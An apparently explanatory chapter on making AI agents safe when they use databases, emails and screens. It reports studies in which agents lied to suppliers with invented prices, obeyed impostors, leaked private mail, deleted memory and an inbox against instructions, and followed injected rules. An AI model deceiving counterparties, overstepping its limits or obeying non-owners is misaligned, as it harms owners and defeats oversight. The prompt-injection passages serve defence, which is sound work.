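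Models did much better when they could run the filter as a search. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 then got everything right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 92.1%, because on 28% of the items it never ran a filter that passed the researchers' check for equivalence with the original. The harness should therefore run the exact filter of a planned deletion as a search and show the matching rows, without letting the model retype or summarise anything. It should run the search and the deletion in one transaction, a group of operations that the database completes entirely or not at all, and keep the matching rows locked between the two.

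Transactions also matter when one task changes several tables. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud and Rahman (2026) crashed model-written programs just before each database, file or email call and then restarted them. Some of the database code survived every crash under the library's default setting, which opens transactions automatically. When that setting was turned off, 54% of this code left the data half-updated. Asking for crash safety helped every model.

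Even a complete write may break a business rule the model can't see. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra on six such rules. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, every statement the models wrote would have silently violated the one being tested. The paper argues for putting the rules in the database itself, which can reject a violating write from any program or agent. The plant's database could reject a second open order for the same tank.

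### Choosing the query interface

| Interface | What the model supplies | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free queries | The whole query | Nothing by itself | Every error described above |
| Agreed business definitions | The names of measures and filters, such as "order value by month" | Improvised joins and private meanings of "order value" | A mistake in a definition affects every answer that uses it |
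| Prepared queries | Values, such as the tank number | Wrong joins, columns and time zones, if the programmer got them right | The wrong value, the wrong query, or a question nobody foresaw |
| Read-only access, combined with any of these | The same as before | Changes to the data | Wrong answers |

A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions. People who know the data define each measure and each permitted join once, and software builds the SQL from these definitions. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on how well the layer describes the data. Its agent failed when a join or column was missing from the layer, and made mistakes in the parts of complex queries that it wrote itself. The company has to keep the definitions up to date, which is worth the effort if many people ask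 similar questions.

The database account's permissions should enforce read-only access. Rao and colleagues also told the model not to change data, and one of their agents rejected queries containing words such as DELETE and DROP. Their list omits TRUNCATE, which empties a table, so a word filter like this should be used with a restricted account.

An agent that has to write to a database can't use a read-only account, and standard restricted accounts offer limited protection. Kaya and colleagues built such accounts from vendors' advice. The accounts stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete rows, and on PostgreSQL and MySQL the loss of original rows was almost unchanged. Most of the models tested had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but the same accounts would still let them delete rows.

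To look up the open order on tank 4, the agent needs a prepared query that takes only the tank's identifier and returns an error if that identifier doesn't exist. To place an order, the agent can call a function that adds one row and has no permission to delete any. Free-form queries through a read-only account are useful for exploring the data, as long as someone checks a result before an action depends on it.

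## Reading emails and other messages

People at the plant may also email the agent, for example to say "tank 4 is nearly empty, send the lorry". A sensor produces a reading whether or not anyone wants a delivery, but a message is a claim that someone made at a certain time, usually for a reason. This email contains both a claim about the tank and a request for a lorry, which need different checks. The claim is true or false depending on the level in the tank, so even a manager with the authority to order deliveries may be wrong about it. Whether to follow the request depends on the sender's role in the company, and an operator who is right about the tank may have no authority to order a delivery.

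Before it acts on a message, the agent needs answers to five questions:

1. Who sent it? The name at the top of an email is whatever the sender typed there, so the agent needs the full address.
2. What does the sender assert, and how could they know it? An operator who read the level off the control panel is only repeating the sensor.
3. What does the sender ask for? The agent should keep the request apart from the claims, because a true claim doesn't make the request legitimate.
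4. As of when? An email sent at 09:10 may describe what someone saw on the night shift. The sender's computer writes the date on an email, so the time at which the company's own server received it is more reliable.
5. Has a later message replaced it? At 09:40 the operator may write that they had read the wrong gauge, perhaps in a chat and not by email. The newest message isn't always the right one, since a colleague who missed the correction may repeat the old figure.

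The company's rules on which source takes priority should be written in code here too, because models often accept a person's statement even when correct sensor data contradicts it.

### What email authentication shows

The basic email protocol lets a sender put any address in the From line. Three standards help the receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address for undeliverable mail and checks whether the server that delivered the message is on it. That domain can differ from the one in the From line.

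With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side adds a digital signature that covers the text and some of the header lines. The receiving server checks the signature with a key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the signed parts after signing.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receivers deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

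Passing SPF, DKIM and DMARC is good evidence that a message came through a system the domain's owner had authorised, but it does not identify the person who sent it. A message from a thief who has logged in to a supplier's mailbox passes all three checks, and so does one from a stranger who has registered a domain with one letter changed. A message in which an honest clerk has mistyped an amount also passes. Failing a check does not prove that a message is forged, because forwarding often breaks SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break a DKIM signature.

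The harness should take the sender-authentication result from the company's own mail server and use ordinary software to compare the sender's domain, letter by letter, with the one in the supplier file. The words "verified sender" in the body of an email don't count as verification, because the sender wrote them.

### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose the lorry brought 25 cubic metres for tank 4 but could unload only 22. The agreed price is €400 per cubic metre. On 2 September the supplier sent invoice 2217 for €10,000, and on 5 September the plant's clerk replied that only 22 cubic metres had gone into the tank. On 9 September an email arrives from the supplier's address and passes DMARC. Its writer apologises, corrects the amount to €8,800, and asks the plant to pay by Friday into an account at a different bank. The two earlier messages appear as quoted text at the bottom of the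 email.

The agent could easily pick the wrong amount, because the €10,000 appears next to the invoice number and the word "total", while the €8,800 appears only once, in a sentence. The harness can reduce this risk by separating the new text from the quoted text. It should also fetch the earlier messages from the company's mailbox, because the sender of the new email can change the quoted text, including the words attributed to the plant's clerk.

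| Field | In the email | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 2217 | Use it to find the order in the company's records |
| Amount | €8,800, with €10,000 in the quoted text | Pay €8,800 only if the records give the same result: 22 × €400 |
| Due date | Friday | Use the payment terms in the contract |
| Bank account | A new one | Hold the payment until a person has confirmed the change by phone |
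| Request to pay | "Please pay" | Start the company's normal payment check |

The corrected amount agrees with the delivery record, so the agent can rely on it. This doesn't verify the new account, because a thief who has been reading the thread would leave the correct amount in place, knowing that the plant will check it.

The person who confirms the account should call the number already in the supplier file, since the number in the email's signature may have been changed along with the account. Replying to the email doesn't work as a check because a thief may control the mailbox. The delay costs little compared with a mistake. If paying a thief loses €8,800 and paying today instead of after the call saves €20 in late fees, the agent should pay today only if it is more than 8,800/8,820, or about 99.8%, sure that the account is right. An engineer can remove the need for that judgement by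 giving the agent a payment tool that accepts only a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount, and always pays into the account in the supplier file, which only a person can change.

### Deliveries that had not arrived

A message can mislead an agent even when its sender is honest and competent. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business and order stock by email. A supplier's confirmation included an expected arrival date, and a second email followed once the goods were in storage.

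Many failed runs started in the same way. On the morning of the expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. It sent a helper program to restock the machine, and the helper reported errors because the storage was empty. The agent could have waited for the second email or checked the inventory again in the afternoon.

Some agents instead drew further false conclusions from the mistake. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. Its daily emails to the supplier ended in a one-second ultimatum. Sonnet also had the best average result, a net worth of $2,218, compared with $844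 for the one person who tried the task, so weak models alone do not explain these runs. The agents also did not generally fail at the point when their memory filled up.

Those models are long out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the benchmark, adds delayed deliveries and suppliers that are dishonest or go out of business. After a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra had an average bank balance of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. These amounts aren't comparable with the 2025 results, because the first version used shorter runs and a different score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. A bank balance doesn't show how many messages an agent misread, but an agent that kept mistaking forecasts for deliveries would hardly stay in business for a year.

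The more recent errors concern how far to trust the sender. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Claude Fable 5.2 was too suspicious, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. It recognised the benchmark and treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It came twelfth, but it also placed small orders and haggled weakly, so suspicion may explain only part of that result. A general instruction to "be sceptical" could still lead an agent to dismiss genuine complaints. Checking the particular claim, for example by looking in the storeroom, avoids both errors.

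The other party in a negotiation may be an agent, and agents also send false claims. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were what its previous distributor had charged. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number, so ordinary memory errors don't explain these cases. An agent that is told about a competitor's quote by email should therefore ask to see the quote itself, or base its offer on its own costs.

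### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many people can write to an agent. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, files and other tools. They had email accounts and used Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner who was supposed to be in charge.

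In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After she pressed it and approved the plan twice, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner's agent no longer had email access, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash had accepted a destructive request from someone with no authority over the account, and it had treated its local copy as the original.

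Ash and other agents also gave away private mail. Ash sent a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them, including the social security number and a bank account number. Jarvis had responded to how the request was worded, but the harm depended on who received the answer. A mail tool can guard against this by returning only messages that the requester sent or received.

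The most serious failure began when a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the existing channel, Ash detected the deception because Discord's user IDs stay the same when a name changes. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. Having the harness compare the ID before the model reads the message would be safer still, since the model might not check it.

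An agent can be right to reject a message but use an unreliable check to confirm its decision. One researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him. To make sure, they messaged the owner's Discord account and got a reply saying he was still himself. A thief in control of the account would have said the same, so the reply was not evidence of who controlled it. The agents also had no way to help an owner who really had lost his accounts. A company needs to arrange a way to do this beforehand, such as a call to a named colleague.

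Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, so the study isn't a comparison of the two models. Doug and Mira had failures too, carrying out file commands for people who weren't their owner.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, the month *Agents of Chaos* appeared, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue couldn't stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

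Nobody in this case sent the agent a misleading message. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relays Yue's account that the large inbox triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a context that has grown too long. If the condensed version left out her condition, the model was working without it. This is plausible and would explain why the small test inbox had caused no trouble. But Yue had also removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and wrote that she might have missed one. Fortune (2026) quotes her post, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) summarizes the case in text marked as AI-generated. These reports all appear to rely on Yue's account, so having several adds little evidence.

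Whatever the cause, the condition Yue set was only text in the agent's context, like the safety rules at PocketOS. An account that could read and label emails but not delete them would still have let the agent make all the suggestions she wanted.

### Text written to steer the agent

A message can also contain text written to make the agent do something its owner doesn't want. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the model reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same context, and only its training inclines it to treat them differently.

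Models can resist such attempts. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused more than 14 variations and remarked that fake signs of authority gave no authority. In another, an agent called Ash followed harmful rules that a non-owner had added to a shared document, removing members from the chat server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. An agent that recognises an obvious attempt may therefore still fail when the text arrives through a source it has already accepted.

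Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results on how well their models resist this kind of attack. Readers should check the number of attempts behind each rate. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and the attempts are independent, a sender who can try 100 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, since $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$. The real chance is higher because a persistent sender also learns from failures. Readers should also check whether the laboratory tested the model alone or with filters that a customer may not have.

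Because no rate above zero is good enough for an irreversible action, the safer design limits what a message can do. Text in a message may supply data, but it may not authorise an action. For the invoice, the system could work like this:

1. The company decides in advance what the agent may do about invoices, and with which tools.
2. A language model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with fields for the invoice number, the amount and the account.
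3. Ordinary software checks the form. The amount must be a number, and the invoice must belong to an open order from that supplier.
4. The agent that can start payments receives the checked form and never sees the email.

Text written to steer the first model can't make it send a payment or delete a file, but it can still make it fill in a false amount, which the comparison with the delivery record should catch. The protection weakens if the form has a field for free-text comments, because the stranger's text then reaches the second agent.

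This design makes the agent less useful. A customer may write, "Please come on Thursday instead and leave the pallets at gate B, the front is closed." A person or an unrestricted agent would do both. The restricted agent's form has a field for a date but none for a gate, so it must pass the email to a person. If 30 emails a day contain a request that no form covers, and each takes a person two minutes, the restriction adds an hour of work a day.

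The company can recover part of that hour by writing rules for common, harmless requests. For example, it might let customers move their own deliveries by up to a week by email. The email then triggers the change, but the company's rule authorises it. A false request does limited damage because the customer gets a notice and can reverse the change. Employees who are entitled to give the agent wider orders can do so after logging in to the company's own system, where the harness can identify them, but they can no longer send a lorry just by emailing from a phone.

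## Checking that data is still true when the action happens

If another pump fills tank 4 while the lorry is on the road, the delivery can spill even though the level reading was correct when it was taken. Checking the reading more closely would not prevent this, so the agent also needs to know how long a fact is likely to stay true.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe a decision with six timestamps. For the delivery they might be:

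| Timestamp | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $t_w$ | The controller records a new level of 76.6% | 13:40 |
| $t_v$ | The sensor last confirms that level | 14:00 |
| $t_d$ | The agent decides to order | 14:10 |
| $t_r$ | The lorry leaves the depot, so the plant can no longer cancel | 14:55 |
| $t_a$ | The lorry starts to unload | 15:10 |
| $t_e$ | Someone sees how the delivery went | 15:30 |

The age of the evidence counts from the last confirmation, $t_v$, and not from the last change, $t_w$. When the action happens, this age has two parts:

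$$t_a - t_v = \underbrace{(t_d - t_v)}_{\text{freshness gap}} + \underbrace{(t_a - t_d)}_{\text{execution gap}}$$

A new reading just before the decision shortens the freshness gap, here 10 minutes, but does nothing about the execution gap of an hour.

### The freshness ceiling

Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, which means that its chance of changing in the next minute is the same however long it has already held. The probability that it lasts for a time $\tau$ is then $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so the probability that it still holds at the time of the action is

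$$e^{-\lambda(t_d - t_v)} \times e^{-\lambda(t_a - t_d)}$$

The factor for the freshness gap is at most 1, so the probability can't exceed $e^{-\lambda(t_a - t_d)}$, however fresh the evidence was at the decision. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling.

Suppose the answer to "is there room for 25 cubic metres?" changes once every two hours on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 per hour. Seventy minutes after the last reading, the probability that the answer still holds is $e^{-0.5 \times 7/6}$, or about 56%. Reading the sensor again at the moment of decision would have raised this only to the ceiling of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. For a ceiling of 95%, the execution gap can be at most $-\ln(0.95)/0.5$ hours, or about 6 minutes. As a rule of thumb, the gap can be at most a twentieth of the average time between changes for a 95% ceiling, and a hundredth for 99%. If the action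 threshold is 0.95, a reading alone isn't enough to justify this order an hour ahead.

The ceiling falls further when an action depends on several facts. The delivery may also need a free unloading bay and a working inlet valve. If all three facts change independently at the same rate, the ceiling is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%.

A later chance to cancel helps more than a fresher reading at the start. If the agent checks again at 14:55, just before the lorry leaves, and cancels if there is no longer room, only the last 15 minutes remain uncertain. The probability that a confirmed delivery still fits is then $e^{-0.125}$, or about 88%. An engineer can raise this probability further by choosing a supplier that is closer to the plant or accepts late cancellations.

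### Facts that do not change at a constant rate

Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts often change in bursts. Other facts change on a schedule, and the formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance that these still hold. Suppose a supplier changes its prices every midnight, an average of once a day. The formula gives a 99% chance that a price read at 23:50 still holds at 00:05, although it changed at midnight. It gives a 37% chance that a price read at 00:05 still holds at 23:50, although the price has not changed. The agent should use the supplier's schedule instead of an average.

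A tank level changes gradually, so the fastest it can change is more informative than a rate of random changes. At 14:00 the tank has room for the delivery of 25 cubic metres, with 3.1 cubic metres to spare. If the other pump can add at most 6 cubic metres an hour, the delivery is certain to fit for the next 31 minutes, provided the reading was right and nothing else can add to the tank.

The formula treats a fact as lost once it has changed, but some facts change back, as when an occupied unloading bay becomes free again. If the bay's free and occupied periods each last two hours on average and end at random, the probability that a bay free now will be free in an hour is $(1 + e^{-1})/2$, or about 68%. The formula's 61% is therefore not an upper limit.

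The engineer can usually estimate how often a fact changes by counting changes in old records. But a record with no changes doesn't rule out a high rate. A fact that has not changed in 30 days could still plausibly change as often as once every 10 days on average, because at that rate about 5% of 30-day periods would contain no changes.

### News for decisions already made

Checking again at the deadline works if the agent knows what to check. In Merimi and colleagues' main example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at an electrical substation, which will cut power to the restaurant's district. The notice names only the substation, so a search for news about the restaurant would miss it.

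The researchers propose a ledger, a stored list of pending decisions with their times, evidence and background facts. Other software compares each new notice with the list and delivers it to the decisions it may affect. At the deadline, the model reads what has arrived and keeps or changes its choice. The share of correct final decisions is

$$A = (1-\pi)K + \pi\,[\rho S + (1-\rho)L]$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of decisions that should change, and $K$ is how often the model keeps a decision that should stand. The decisive news reaches a decision with probability $\rho$. The model makes the needed change with probability $S$ if the news arrives and $L$ if it doesn't. The formula separates delivery, which determines $\rho$, from judgement, which determines $K$, $S$ and $L$.

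The researchers tested this on fictional decisions with five models. When the agent had perfect information at the time of the decision and received no news afterwards, between 36% and 50% of the final choices were right, which exactly matched the share of decisions in each set where the original choice should have stood. They present this as confirmation of the ceiling, but the test guaranteed that result because a decision without news kept its original choice and no model reviewed it. Only real records can show whether real facts change at a constant rate.

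The tests of delivery are more informative. In a set of 128 decisions, some decisive notices used another name for something the choice depended on, or named something further back, like the substation. A keyword search compared each notice with different parts of the ledger:

| What the search used | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, out of 96 | Correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct, Qwen3-235B | Correct, Ministral 8B |
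|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| That text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| That text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| No search, every notice delivered | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

When a model makes a decision, it writes a short list of events that would spoil the plan, called watch conditions. For the delivery, these might include "another pump starts filling tank 4" and "the unloading bay closes". The list prevents most misleading notices because it leaves out facts about the tank that don't affect the delivery.

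After decisive news arrived, the models changed their choice in at least 90% of cases. The weaker models also often changed it after related news that left the best choice the same. In those cases, Claude kept every decision, Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. When the news was about a disruption that would end before the planned activity began, both weaker models abandoned every plan.

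Half of the decisions in this set needed to change, so the results understate how harmful this eagerness to change decisions would be in practice. If only one in ten decisions that receive related news needed to change, a model that made every needed change but kept only 40.6% of the decisions that should stand would be right in about 47% of cases. A model that ignored all news would be right in 90%. Ordinary software can compare the times of the disruption and the action before the model sees the notice. In another set of 75 decisions, a simple rule that does this raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. The difference comes from only seven decisions and could be chance, but the rule takes almost no computation.

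### When agents decide to look again

An agent without such a ledger has to judge whether information in its context is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called TicToc. Its 76 scenarios range from regulations and archives, which rarely change, to share prices and auctions, which can change within seconds. In each conversation, the agent gets information from a tool, and some time later the user asks a question that depends on it.

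At least five people judged whether the agent in each case should answer from what it had or call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which the judges clearly favored one option. They scored each model separately on the cases that needed a new call and those that didn't, then averaged the two scores. Guessing or calling the tool every time would score 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. This was expected, because the researchers used each conversation three times with different delays, and the three versions look the same without timestamps. More surprisingly, no model scored above 65% even when every message had a timestamp. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people saw a need.

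The models seem to have made little use of timestamps. They called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp. Stating the elapsed time outright helped little, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A general reminder in the instructions also helped little, but detailed rules with examples clearly helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Further training considerably raised the scores of small open-weight models.

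The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% result is weak evidence of what current models can do. The test also measures agreement with judges about when they would want a new check, and a fact they wouldn't have rechecked could still have changed. But engineers don't have to wait for models with a better sense of time. The harness can calculate the data's age from two timestamps and force a new reading when it exceeds a limit.

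### Memories that are out of date

Agents that work for weeks or months also rely on saved notes and old conversations, and often nobody tells them when a saved fact is no longer true. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The agent should stop recommending cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped.

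The STALE benchmark has 400 such scenarios. In some, the new statement concerns the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as the leg does the commute. The best of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall, and GPT-5.4 15.7%. Gemini's results depended strongly on how the user asked:

| Type of request | Same fact changed | Another fact changed |
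|---|---|---|
| A direct question about whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary task that mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% |

Workplace requests often assume something that is no longer true. Suppose an email says that the crew has cleaned tank 4 and connected it to the ethanol line. A week later, a manager asks the agent to "order the usual diesel for tank 4". If the agent follows the request, it orders the wrong liquid, even though it might have correctly answered a direct question about the tank.

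An agent can find newer information and still answer wrongly. LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for agents, found the new statement for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact. When it did, the agent's answer was still wrong 99% of the time. When a new statement arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old one too, but it marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides which old information has become invalid when it saves new information, rather than when someone asks. It raised the score of the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary tasks, where the prototype reached 32% and 43%. Chao and colleagues also developed the benchmark, so they were well placed to do well on it.

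Some of the expected conclusions are also debatable. In one example, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that they no longer live there. But the user might be on holiday, so a sensible agent would ask. New facts can also stop being true, for example when a broken leg heals.

For facts that change often, an engineer can avoid much of the problem of outdated data by having the agent save where to find the information instead of the information itself. The note "tank 4: read the level from the pressure sensor" stays useful much longer than "tank 4: 77%".

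### Pages that change while the model is thinking

On a screen, the execution gap is the time between the screenshot and the click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23, for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. With so few tasks, the true average could plausibly be from 4 to 9 seconds. For Android phones, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

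Ordinary websites change a lot in that time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news site where an advertisement loads late and covers the link the agent was about to click. A price or stock figure can also change while the page looks the same, and a one-time login code can expire before the agent submits it. In the paper's tests, all ten browser agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked on a named element instead of a screen position often coped when the layout moved, but they still failed when a value changed. For example, if a user wants a ticket for at most $600 and the price rises from $500 to $700 during the delay, the agent can click the correct button and still exceed the user's limit.

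*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated the effect of the delay from the difficulty of watching a changing screen. When one agent saw the changing pictures but its response stayed valid however long it took, it succeeded in 96% of trials. Its success rate fell to 29% when changes on the screen could make the response wrong. The agent could evidently handle the changing pictures, and most of its failures came from the screen changing before it responded.

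In another of their tests, an agent has to click a moving balloon. When it clicked where the balloon had been in its original screenshot, it always missed at the higher speeds. When software updated the position from the latest screenshot just before the click, it always hit, although the model took just as long. Clicking the balloon was still the right choice, and only the coordinates were out of date. Such tasks are designed so that old coordinates fail, so the gain on an ordinary order page would be smaller. But the same method works for any detail that can change without altering the plan, such as a login code.

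If the plan itself may no longer be right, the software should cancel the action. Jiang and colleagues have the browser record changes to a page's elements, text and layout while the model is running. Just before the action, their software checks this record and, if anything has changed, stops the action and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Xu's software instead takes a second screenshot and compares it with the original, which adds less than 0.1 seconds.

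A check that reacts to every change can stop the agent from working at all. Xu's check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target have changed, which is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but Xu had set the limit for a quiet desktop, and a page with a video or a rotating advertisement would exceed it constantly. On such pages, it makes more sense to check only the target and the values the decision depends on. For the ticket, the harness would read the price again from the page's code and compare it with $600.

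Su and colleagues use a small model to monitor the screen continuously and distinguish relevant changes from harmless ones. It can interrupt the main model when a dialog appears, or discard a click whose target has gone. It also detects when a page has finished loading. Most agents wait for a fixed time instead, which ranges from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official scripts. If the wait is too short, they may capture a half-loaded page. So far, there is better evidence that the small model saves time than that it prevents errors. On 100 desktop tasks, it cut the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by a third, but the success rate hardly changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3% without it. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks that may be chance.

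### Timestamps, expiry times and conditional writes

The harness can do most of this checking if every tool result includes the time when the data was last verified. The harness should calculate the data's age itself and add the expected delay before the action. This only works if the clocks agree. If a sensor's clock is 10 minutes fast, a 12-minute-old reading will appear to be 2 minutes old.

A single age limit for all data would be too strict for some facts and too loose for others, so each type needs its own expiry time. For the plant, the list might look like this:

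| Data | What changes it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Level in tank 4 | Pumps | When the fastest pump could have used up the margin, here after 31 minutes |
| Supplier's price | A new price list every midnight | At midnight |
| Whether the unloading bay is free | Lorries arriving at irregular times | After a twentieth of the average time between changes, for 95% |
| Login code | Its own time limit | At the time the issuer states |
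| Capacity of tank 4 | Building work | When a maintenance notice names the tank |
| Whether an open order exists | Anyone placing an order | Immediately, so the agent must check as it writes |

When a value expires, the harness should replace it in the context with a note such as "level reading expired, read again". If the old number stays there, the model may keep using it.

For an action that is hard to undo, the tool should read the data again when it runs, even if the data has not expired. The valve tool already does this by reading both level sensors before it opens the valve. Another program can still act in the short gap between the read and the action. For example, two agents may both check whether tank 4 has an open order, find none, and each place one.

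A conditional write closes this gap by making the check and the change a single operation. Suppose the table of tanks has a version number that goes up with every change. The agent read version 7, when no order was open, and now wants to record order 2231:

```sql
UPDATE tanks
SET open_order = 2231, version = 8
WHERE tank = 'TK-04' AND version = 7;
```

If another agent has changed the row in the meantime, its version is already 8, so the condition matches nothing and the order isn't recorded. The database reports zero changed rows rather than an error, so the tool has to turn that result into an explicit failure to make the agent read the row again. The tool should send the order to the supplier only after the write has succeeded. Purchases can work in a similar way if the seller's interface accepts a maximum price with the order, because the seller then checks the limit at the moment of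 sale.

A lock prevents other programs from changing the data until the agent has finished. It suits cases where conflicts are frequent or starting again would take a lot of work. But if an agent holds a lock while its model runs for six seconds, every other order for that tank has to wait, and if the agent crashes, the lock may stay in place. Any lock that an agent holds for longer than a moment should therefore expire automatically. The agent may not detect that its lock has expired, so its write should still include the version check.

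Conditional writes and locks protect only against changes made through the database. If an operator fills tank 4 by hand, its row can still be at version 7. To keep the space free for the lorry, the plant would have to block the other pump and the manual valve until the delivery is over.

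## Catching tool results that are wrong but look right

Expiry times and version checks protect an agent against data that has changed, but some results are already wrong when the tool returns them. *Tools Fail* (2024) notes that a mistake in the agent's request often produces an error message, while most failures inside a tool are silent. The agent has to detect these silent failures, work out their source and plan a way around them.

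*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the first of these steps with six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Software between the agent and its tools injected one fault per run. When the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%.

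The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If one result in 100 is silently wrong and an agent's reports are as reliable as they were in this test, only about 2% of the results it flags will be wrong. It is therefore better to respond to an agent's stated doubt by running a more reliable check than by rejecting the value.

### Half the rows, added up correctly

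Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, followed such errors through to the final answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. They then injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the truth and sorted it into one of three groups: correct, fabricated, or an honest failure, in which the agent gave no result or said that the data was unavailable. For six of the faults, the percentages were:

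| What the tool did | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned incomplete data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Returned malformed data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Refused permission | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timed out | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
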